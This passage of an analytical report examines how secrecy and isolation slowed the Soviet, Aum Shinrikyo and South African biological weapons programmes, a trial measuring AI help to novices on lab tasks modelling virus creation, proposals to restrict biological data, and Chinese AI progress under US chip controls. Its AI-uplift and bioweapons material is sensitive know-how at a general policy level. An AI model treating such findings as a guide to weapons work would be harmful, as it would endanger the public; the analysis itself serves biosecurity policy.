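Smithson, drawing largely on defectors, lists many altered organisms as successes. Zilinskas also writes that the programme carried out some of the changes its scientists had proposed. The accounts of success and failure conflict less if the successes were laboratory results and the failures were weapons. A laboratory can produce an altered organism years before anyone can turn it into a reliable weapon, and many never get that far. The evidence fits this explanation, but outsiders cannot check most of the claims.

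The verdict on the programme also depends on what counts as success, because a programme can fall well short of its military requirements and still be extremely dangerous. Hymans complains that Ouagrham-Gormley never defines a working biological weapon. He notes that the accidental leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed people nearby, might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city.

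Writers also disagree about how the Soviets could deliver their biological weapons. Carus reports that some believe the Soviets had intercontinental missiles with biological warheads in service, and that Leitenberg and Zilinskas reject this. He accepts that their history is better at showing what the Soviets did not do than what they did. The two historians could describe only two weapons in any detail, and Carus finds it hard to believe that such a large programme produced so little. Either it performed very badly or its more successful weapons are still secret.

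Defectors' evidence is limited by the positions they held in the programme. Alibek could see more than almost anyone else at Biopreparat, but Biopreparat was only one part of the programme, and the defence ministry's own institutes remain closed to outsiders. Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former scientists how the military meant to use the weapons, but none had held a high enough clearance to know, and they could only guess from conversations with military colleagues. Some claims rest on very few witnesses. For example, Smithson cites only Alibek's memoir and one other work for her statement that Mikhail Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar plan for the programme in 1987.

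Besides interviews, the historians used Central Committee papers and declassified British and American documents, according to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. Even so, Ludgate (2012), in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, reports that the historians call the existing picture of the programme incomplete and say it comes from a few primary sources that are often flawed. Almost nothing is known about the agriculture ministry's work or the laboratories that served the intelligence services. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the programme continued under the Russian government at least into the 1990s. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, but later Russian officials have insisted that it was purely defensive.

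### Other countries' programmes

The Soviet record looks less unusual beside those of other countries. In a study that Paxton cites, Carus examined 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. He concluded that 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one and 18 probably never had one. Ouagrham-Gormley believes that only the United States and the Soviet Union ever produced working weapons, and that neither got results that matched its spending.

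The American programme is the more useful comparison. It ran for 27 years, recruited from major universities and broke no treaty that its government had joined. American geneticists had never had to hide. Yet former staff told Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about 20 years to learn to work with their chosen organisms. By the time Nixon closed the programme, it had cost about $700 million and produced a small stock of bombs and no missile. Some of the Soviet delay therefore came from the difficulty of the work and would have happened even without Lysenko or the KGB.

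Iraq's programme ran from 1974 to 1996 and achieved much less, despite money and foreign suppliers. Ouagrham-Gormley blames missing expertise, a secretive organisation and interference by political leaders, and finds similar faults in smaller programmes, including South Africa's. Hymans points out that Iraq began with reasonably good scientists, but the regime soon replaced them with party loyalists. The Soviet Union also required most institute directors to be party members, yet it still promoted people who were both loyal and good scientists, such as Ovchinnikov.

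### Foreign isolation, secrecy and political control

Isolation from foreign science probably delayed important news by months at most. Baev read about bacterial genes in a British journal, and Ovchinnikov could ask Western colleagues. The loss of personal contact must have caused a longer delay, perhaps a few years, because weapons scientists could not learn new techniques in the laboratories that had invented them. The evidence is too limited for a firm estimate.

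Domestic secrecy slowed the programme throughout its life. It delayed Vector's transfer by at most the five years that Vector needed, but a programme with dozens of institutes had many such transfers to make. Most of Biopreparat's institutes also could not check one another's work, whereas the closed American and Soviet nuclear laboratories at least let a rival laboratory examine theirs.

Political control of science did the most damage. By the rough estimate above, Lysenko's ban on genetics left the programme short of experienced geneticists for up to eight years after 1971. The ban also explains why a country with excellent physicists started so far behind in biology. It had little effect on the first generation of weapons, which did not depend on modern genetics, and might have made little difference to the military if genetic engineering had never been invented.

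These delays overlapped, so adding them together would exaggerate the total. The shortage of geneticists made each remaining specialist more valuable, but secrecy then kept them from teaching anyone outside a single institute. Foreign visits would have helped most during the shortage, when the government allowed hardly any.

A comparison with civilian Soviet biology could better separate the causes of the lag. Civilian institutes inherited the same damage from Lysenko and their scientists also had trouble travelling, but they could publish and talk to one another. If they caught up with the West faster than Biopreparat did, the difference would suggest how much secrecy slowed Biopreparat. The comparison would be imperfect, because Biopreparat had more money and at least five institutes of the Academy of Sciences did both civilian and weapons work.

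## Small biological programmes in Japan and South Africa, and what information adds

The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff and a superpower's funding. The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo and the South African military ran far smaller programmes in the 1980s and 1990s. Neither is known to have caused mass casualties with a biological agent, although both could read published biology. Their records help show whether small programmes lack written information or something else. This question matters more now that AI models can explain published science to anyone.

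### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and later decided that his followers should bring it about. The sect had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. In 1990 it spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. According to Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, this humiliation seems to have turned the sect towards mass violence.

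Bleek's account draws on a study he had worked on in its early stages, led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Danzig's team interviewed leading members, including some on death row. Apparently nobody had questioned them closely about the biological programme before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people. The evidence therefore depends heavily on what convicted men remembered years later.

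The sect had plenty of money. Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book puts the cost of the biological programme at about $10 million over six years, and Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, also describes impressive resources and dedicated staff. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle carried out the sect's crimes, while ordinary members staffed its weapons facilities, often without knowing what they were for. One senior member was a doctor. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, but the work fell outside his speciality and he lacked the tacit knowledge it required.

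Aum's fear of the police cut the programme off from people who could have helped it. The group avoided legitimate suppliers in case investigators traced an attack back to it, and relied on its own members and at least one sympathiser. In autumn 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Members concluded that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They did not resume the biological work until 1992, more than a year later.

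Aum carried out several biological attacks in 1990 and 1993, none of which is known to have harmed anyone. Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into unproductive work. Bleek doubts that they were a trick. The sect did kill people with sarin, a chemical nerve agent, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995, after which police arrested its leaders.

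Aum's chemical programme had the same leader and the same need for secrecy, so these factors cannot fully explain why only the biological one failed. Danzig's team suggested that making biological weapons requires more hands-on knowledge than making chemical ones, which chemists may be able to do from documents. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of debates about synthetic biology, notes that other scholars reject such a sharp distinction. The sociologist Harry Collins finds that even using a bread machine that comes with a manual requires tacit knowledge. Bleek thinks Aum's bungling mattered as much as the difficulty of the task, so a better-run group might have got further.

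### Project Coast

South Africa's military began Project Coast, its chemical and biological weapons programme, in 1981, when the white minority government was fighting in Angola and facing growing resistance at home. *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002), the main published history, gives 1995 as the programme's official end. But Gould's doctoral thesis, *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981-1995* (2006), says the government terminated it in 1993.

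The programme's aims included new agents for controlling crowds, covert means of assassination and protective equipment for troops. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran it through front companies. Roodeplaat Research Laboratories did the biological work and Delta G Scientific the chemical work. The programme cost more than $30 million over twelve years, according to Ouagrham-Gormley's book.

International sanctions isolated South Africa much more than they isolated Project Coast. Basson was free to learn and buy what he could abroad. In their preface to the history, Laurie Nathan and Patricia Lewis write that secrecy, a lack of civilian control and the complicity of foreigners allowed so few people to do so much under sanctions. Gould argues that the United States had enough information to know about the programme, but did not press South Africa to end it until 1993, shortly before the country's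 first democratic election. The programme's limited results are therefore poor evidence of what sanctions can achieve.

Gould and Folb found that the programme made tear gas on a large scale and other chemical and biological agents in small quantities. People working for the government used some of these agents to murder or try to murder individuals it saw as threats, and at least once somebody tried to infect a whole community. Gould and Folb found no evidence of large-scale production of biological agents for weapons, but many documents are still missing. Basson stood trial from October 1999 to April 2002, and the judge acquitted him on every charge.

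Ouagrham-Gormley's book counts Project Coast among the failures because the programme produced only poisons for assassination, although assassination was one of its main purposes. Project Coast does not show whether a small state programme that tried hard to build larger weapons could have achieved more.

| | Aum Shinrikyo | Project Coast |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | about 6 years, with a break of more than a year | 12 to 14 years |
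| Cost | about $10 million | over $30 million |
| Staff | a small inner circle, with helpers who often did not know the purpose | scientists working in front companies |
| Outside contacts | few, for fear of the police | foreign support despite sanctions |
| Documented result | no known casualties from biological attacks | agents used in assassinations, no large-scale biological weapons |

### Secrecy, recruits and unwelcome news

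Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy and poor organisation hold back small biological programmes in the same way as large ones. Aum fits this argument well. One contributor to the discussion by Eden and colleagues notes that the sect lost tacit knowledge when it moved operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

Secrecy affected Project Coast differently. South Africa had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, and Gould finds that this commitment did not stop the programme but shaped its structure, because officials had to hide it at home and abroad. In 1986 the head of Roodeplaat lost his job over an alleged breach of secrecy, and a dentist from the special forces replaced him.

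Aum could trust only believers, which left it few specialists to choose from. Members who had taken part in a killing could hardly leave, which helped keep the staff together. South Africa's Project Coast could hire trained scientists. Ouagrham-Gormley classes Aum's staff as novices and most of Project Coast's as specialists without experience of biological weapons. Trained recruits may be one reason Project Coast achieved more, though it also had more money and at least twice as much time.

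Neither organisation was good at recognising when its work was going badly. Ouagrham-Gormley's book reports that harsh penalties for failure led Aum's staff to fake results. Bleek attributes the decision to restart the biological work in 1992 to Asahara's whims, and few people in a sect built around his prophecies were willing to tell him that his plan was failing. In South Africa, a committee of senior officers supervised Basson, but Gould describes its practical and financial oversight as weak. This allowed people to misuse the programme's money and officers to deny knowledge of parts of the programme.

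### Whether documents are enough

One of the bird flu studies whose publication was disputed in 2011 and 2012 took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, according to Philip Egert in the discussion by Eden and colleagues. The journal article was eight pages, too short to hold most of what the team had learned. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls it a myth that open genetic data and cheaper DNA are making biology easy for outsiders to misuse.

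Many specialists still hold this view. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory held in March 2026. Participants thought AI and other new technologies could help terrorists but could not replace the many skills that a biological weapon requires. They also thought apocalyptic groups, the ones most likely to want such a weapon, were too few and too small to develop one.

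But the same summary says that technical barriers "seem low" and that nobody has a good explanation for the near-absence of biological attacks. One possible reason is that most terrorists want a dramatic attack that everyone can attribute to them, and an outbreak of disease might go unnoticed for some time. The rarity of biological attacks is therefore weak evidence that they are difficult.

AI models could make documents more useful, because they can answer a reader's questions and explain what a paper leaves out. This help resembles some of the informal advice that an isolated scientist loses.

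### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether this kind of help improves laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use both AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five laboratory tasks that together model the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

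Participants could not ask anyone for help, because the researchers blocked email and messaging and gave no technical instruction. The trial therefore shows how much people can do with written and recorded information when they have no contact with anyone more skilled.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

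AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not originally planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling of the success rate. The same model gave an estimate of 1.3 times for the whole core sequence, also with a wide interval.

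The trial was too small to rule out an important benefit. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the low success rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The novices' results also provide little evidence about how much AI helps experts. A trained scientist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, whereas the novices often could not get accurate help. Hong and colleagues cite other work in which AI sped up trained researchers. If experts benefit more, AI might have been more useful to a programme like Project Coast, which employed scientists, than to Aum.

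Newer models may also give different results. Most of the models in the trial dated from the first half of 2025, although the researchers added two newer ones in August. More specialised biological models have since appeared, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case. But the trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped and supplied laboratory and did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

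A lack of written information does not seem to be the main obstacle for untrained people, since more than nine in ten failed with the whole internet available. But tacit knowledge can be less of a barrier than experts suppose. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show some of what a mentor would demonstrate.

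### Restricting the most hazardous data

In late 2014 the United States paused certain studies of influenza and two other respiratory viruses while it developed a policy on experiments that could make them more dangerous. Recent proposals to restrict research focus more on AI.

In February 2025 scientists marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had discussed the risks of early genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers then endorsed a call to prevent the misuse of biological AI. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposed sorting biological data into five levels by how much they could help an AI model acquire dangerous capabilities. Each level would add further controls on access. The argument for controlling data is that a biological model's capabilities depend heavily on its training data.

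This plan would keep most data open and restrict only a narrow band that substantially increases the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). It may still conflict with the Genesis Mission, a White House project announced in late 2025 to train AI on very large collections of scientific data.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes controls on the finished tools. It would sort tools by risk and give the riskier ones only to users whose identity and purpose the provider had checked. The provider could also monitor how people used them. This works only while the provider keeps control of the tool, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

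### Time gained and time lost

The case for restricting hazardous data to approved researchers is that work on vaccines and detection could then get ahead of misuse, which is the aim of Bostrom's differential technological development. The restriction would probably delay small groups longer than states, since a state with good laboratories could produce similar data itself.

The failures of Aum and the novices in the trial, who had plenty to read, weaken this case less than they seem to, because neither group used the kind of AI model that the new proposals mainly address. Bloomfield and colleagues are concerned with models trained on biological data, which might do design work that would otherwise require a human specialist. The novices had only general-purpose models. The people best able to use a biological model would probably already have laboratory skills, so restriction makes more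 sense as a way to slow skilled people than to stop beginners.

In her book, Ouagrham-Gormley opposes restrictions on publication because they can make it harder for health authorities to prepare for an outbreak and can lead other countries to suspect that the United States is using the hidden data for weapons. Soviet weapons scientists had a similar suspicion after the American programme ended. Her argument concerns scientific papers and predates current biological AI models, but a foreign government could be equally suspicious of a closed database.

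Vaccine development is the clearest example of the harm restriction could do. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires both proposals, examines how the data levels would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Vaccine developers began work from the virus's genetic sequence, which scientists put online in January 2020. If checking users had taken two weeks and cases were doubling every week, developers would have started when there were four times as many cases. These figures are hypothetical, and a good system might approve established laboratories in advance.

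Restricting access to data could also weaken detection. Participants in the Livermore workshop expected AI to help identify an attack and its source, and considered new technologies a net benefit for defence. If only approved laboratories have the relevant data, fewer people can develop such tools or notice something those laboratories have missed. Scientists in poorer countries might find it hardest to get approval, although an outbreak could easily start there.

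Publicly available information does not guarantee a warning either. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from an Aum building. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

An emergency exception for new outbreaks would reduce the harm to vaccine development and detection. But officials often wouldn't yet know whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate when they had to decide whether to release the data.

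## Chinese AI development under chip controls and shrinking contact

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow Chinese AI mainly by restricting hardware. This is nearly the opposite of the scientific boycott after 1914, which cut scientists off from foreign colleagues and recent journals. Chinese AI developers can still read foreign papers and download foreign software, but they cannot freely buy the best chips. By most measures their models trail the best American ones by four to eight months. The short lag could mean that the controls have failed, or that a follower gains a lot from the exchange that continues.

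### What the United States restricts

In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues write that the October 2022 controls covered both the most powerful chips for training large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and the equipment for making chips. Without that equipment, China cannot easily replace the chips the controls block.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, both loosened and tightened them in 2026. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. Officials now review each application individually. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The buyer must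 also screen its own customers so that barred organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

The licence requirement applies to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operates, so Chinese companies cannot avoid it by buying through a foreign branch. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed this scope in guidance issued in May.

Renting computing power was easier than buying chips, and data centres in Southeast Asia have leased it to Chinese customers since the controls began. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

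On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued rules to block China's indirect access to advanced American chips, due to take effect three days later. The rules require companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licences for advanced chips, and also target overseas data centres that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. They aim to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

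Under these rules, a Chinese developer in December 2026 cannot legally import Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. It may get some less powerful chips under licence, and it should find renting chips abroad harder than it was a few months earlier.

### What still crosses the border

Papers, software and open-weight models still move fairly freely in both directions. US government testers, for example, downloaded the Chinese models they examined from Hugging Face, a public website. This could change, since Singh reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models and that developers in China are worried.

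China has recently made it harder to leave the country. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Beijing has restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since earlier in the year. In September it emerged that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also need approval, even for short trips. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports separate rules, in force since 15 September, that allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security.

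These measures directly restrict travel but not publication. They could help Chinese laboratories keep their staff. Yugoslavia's bomb programme lost scientists who had gone to work in the West, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. But senior researchers lose some of the informal advice they would pick up abroad, and Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers, before the restrictions apply to them.

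Chinese developers can also learn from finished foreign products by training their own models partly on text that a rival's model has produced, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, so it is not a neutral source. Atomic bomb projects did not have this form of leakage, because nobody could put problems to a finished bomb and learn from its answers.

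### Measuring the lag

The lag is usually measured as the time between a leading model's release and that of a follower that performs about as well on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined many benchmarks into one index and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months.

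In a separate comparison published in May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed models, whose parameters the developers keep private. The gap had averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Several of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, but the two categories only partly overlap. Google and OpenAI have also released open-weight models, and Alibaba offers some of its models only as an online service.

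The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

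The US government tests models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and put it about eight months behind. Its method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

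P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI chooses the values that best fit all the results, then finds when American models had reached the same capability. V4 Pro matched GPT-5 from August 2025, a lag of eight months. CAISI's scores also imply that GPT-5.5, released within a day of V4 Pro, had more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a large difference in capability between models available on the same day.

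DeepSeek's results placed V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI estimated a longer lag, partly because it used tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some that were not public. V4 Pro scored 96% on a mathematics benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 99%, but on a private software test they scored 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also raises the possibility that private tests exaggerate the gap, because outside companies that host the open models may run them badly.

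Britain's similar body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It covers only cyber skills, and puts DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 (from the Beijing company Z.ai) 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

GLM-5.2's estimated lag depends heavily on the test used. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives different lags for general capability and cyber. An independent calculation by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives the shortest lag, using an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

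| Test of GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | Closest earlier American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, general | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| yaroslavvb, general | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |

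Later estimates do not show the gap closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. It also lists a September estimate that open-weight models are about 7 months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The estimates do not show that the gap widened either, because these tests differ from the earlier ones.

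### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

The strongest claim that China had caught up came in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The tests came from Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. Kimi also ranked above Anthropic's previous flagship in Arena's general text ranking and cost 40% less.

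Government tests were less favourable. In a joint preliminary evaluation by the American and British institutes, Kimi beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests distillation as a possible reason. CAISI, the American institute, warns that Kimi's score is less certain than the others because it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

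Both results can be right, because a company can match its rivals at popular uses while remaining behind on harder or less familiar tasks. The gains for users do seem real. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

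The size of the lag also depends on how it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had what the follower has today, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has today. All the figures above are backward-looking, and nobody can know the forward-looking gap yet. In April 2026 two American models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will match them.

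American companies also sometimes keep their most capable models unreleased. When they do, comparing public releases understates how far Chinese developers are behind the best existing model.

### What DeepSeek invented and what it borrowed

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a Chinese laboratory doing a lot with limited compute. Its R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and speculatively guesses that o1, the OpenAI model R1 rivalled, took ten times as many. It also cautions that many claims about how cheaply DeepSeek made R1 are overstated.

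Some of this efficiency came from DeepSeek's own research. Epoch AI gives two examples, MLA and GRPO. MLA reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of the text it is working on. GRPO reduces the computing power needed to train a model by trial and error. The model produces several answers to the same question, and the training favours those that score above the group's average, so it doesn't need a second model to estimate how good an answer ought to be.

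DeepSeek built both methods on foreign work. MLA modifies part of the Transformer, the basic design Google researchers published in 2017, which nearly all large language models use. GRPO adapts a training method from OpenAI. American companies also discovered scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more compute, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model.

R1 was partly an independent rediscovery, because OpenAI published little about how it had trained o1 and DeepSeek had to find a working method itself. But o1 had shown that reasoning training was worth the expense, and several laboratories followed within months. DeepSeek could respond quickly because it already had a strong general model, V3, to build on. By Epoch AI's estimates, training V3 took most of the compute that went into R1.

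These contributions cannot be divided into percentages, because DeepSeek would have had little to improve without the American designs. Its inventions also do not give it a lasting advantage, since it publishes its methods and American laboratories with far more chips can use them.

### Failed controls or useful exchange?

If the controls had failed completely, Chinese developers would have about as much compute as they could afford. There is some evidence of large leaks. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, but it is unclear how strong his evidence is. Remote access has been a larger and better documented gap, and until November much of it was apparently legal.

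But Chinese developers still have far less compute than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) combined. Part of this difference is due to money, since Z.ai's 2025 revenue was only $105 million and it could hardly have matched Anthropic's spending even with unrestricted access to chips. The compute gap therefore shows that smuggling has not overwhelmed the controls, but not how much of the gap the controls caused.

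One argument that exchange helps Chinese developers is that they achieve similar results with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 10²⁵ calculations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, although the second figure is speculative. By CAISI's measure the two models are about equally capable, so DeepSeek reached the same level eight months later with roughly a seventh of the compute. As the follower, it could read papers, study finished models and avoid some of the mistakes the leader made in finding out what worked.

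Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation for how laboratories short of compute keep up. It guesses that distillation could cut the compute they need several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A model trained this way may do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and developers still need their own trial-and-error training to produce strong reasoning. Copying others' methods also helps, though Epoch AI doubts it can close a tenfold gap, because the leaders copy too.

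Continuing international exchange seems to explain more of the Chinese laboratories' short lag than chips that get past the controls do. But the two explanations are compatible, because borrowed methods are of little use without chips to run them on. There is no comparison from before the controls to help separate the two, because the current race started with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, a month after the controls began.

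The next year or two may provide a better test. If rented and smuggled chips have kept the lag short, the November rules should lengthen it, provided officials enforce them. If exchange has mattered more, the lag should grow mainly when American companies withhold their models and methods. Both changes could happen at once, which would make it hard to separate their effects.

Whether the chip controls have failed also depends on their purpose. They have not stopped Chinese companies from producing models close to the American frontier, but they may have kept those companies from catching up or moving ahead, and from running good models for as many users as they would like. Benchmarks don't measure how many users a company can serve.

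### Why chips may matter more than papers

A laboratory that knows exactly how a rival built its model still has to train its own. In an example from Epoch AI, the training run takes three months, during which the rival moves further ahead. AI laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, not the final run. MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more on experiments than on final training, so even with free access to published results, they have had to find out for themselves what works.

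A simple calculation shows how a chip shortage could slow research. Let s be the share of research time that depends on compute, and let f be the compute a laboratory has as a fraction of what it would otherwise have. If it runs the same experiments as before, its research speed is

p = 1/((1 − s) + s/f)

If half of the work depends on compute, halving the supply lowers p to about 0.67, close to the figure for American biochemists during the boycott, and cutting it to a tenth lowers p to about 0.18. The actual loss should be smaller because real laboratories would change their experiments. They can choose smaller tests, look for methods that need less compute, as DeepSeek did, or rely on results from experiments that others have run.

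Papers and chips can partly replace each other. A published result saves a laboratory the experiments needed to find it, which helps most when the laboratory is short of chips. Chinese developers might lose relatively little from a shortage of either chips or papers alone, but a great deal from a shortage of both.

China also can't easily make up for missing chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips are catching up in specifications, but their software is unreliable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to use domestic ones at extra cost when they have to. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, it thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, partly because American companies are building enormous data centres.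 It is less sure about the longer run, when China may have a stronger chip industry. The American uranium monopoly had a similarly temporary effect on the Soviet Union.

### Why the lag is not the delay

The lag is how far China trails the United States, while the delay is how far China trails where it would have been under normal exchange. Nobody knows whether Chinese laboratories would have been level with, behind or ahead of American ones without the controls. If they would have been level, the whole lag is delay. If they would have been behind anyway, because they started later or had less money, the delay is shorter than the lag. If they would have been ahead, the delay is longer than the lag.

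Even a perfect estimate of today's delay would not show what full isolation would do. A follower that keeps a steady distance from the leader is moving at the leader's speed, partly because it keeps receiving the leader's results. If those results stopped arriving, it would have to move at its own speed. As before, a stop of D years costs D(1 − p) years of progress. If the lag at the start was G, the leader's pace did not change and the follower would otherwise have kept up, the new lag would be

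G + D(1 − p)

Three years of full isolation would lengthen China's lag from 7 months to about 11 months if its labs advanced at 90% of the frontier's pace, 18 months at 70% and 25 months at 50%. We cannot work out which pace is right from measurements of the current lag, because they come from years when papers, models and ideas were still arriving.

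## AI companies that keep their methods secret, and a full stop to exchange

A Chinese laboratory cut off from American results, or a leading American company cut off from all outside results, would have to advance at its own pace. The American company would probably lose less, because its rivals already hide most of their methods. But outsiders still supply it with chips, recruits, academic ideas and evidence of what is possible, and nobody has measured how fast it would advance without these.

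If the border were closed, an American AI company could still hire Americans and study its American rivals' products. A company that received no papers, recruits or outside models from anywhere would lose more. As long as chips keep arriving, a closed border would therefore slow a company at most as much as that complete isolation would.

### What the companies keep secret

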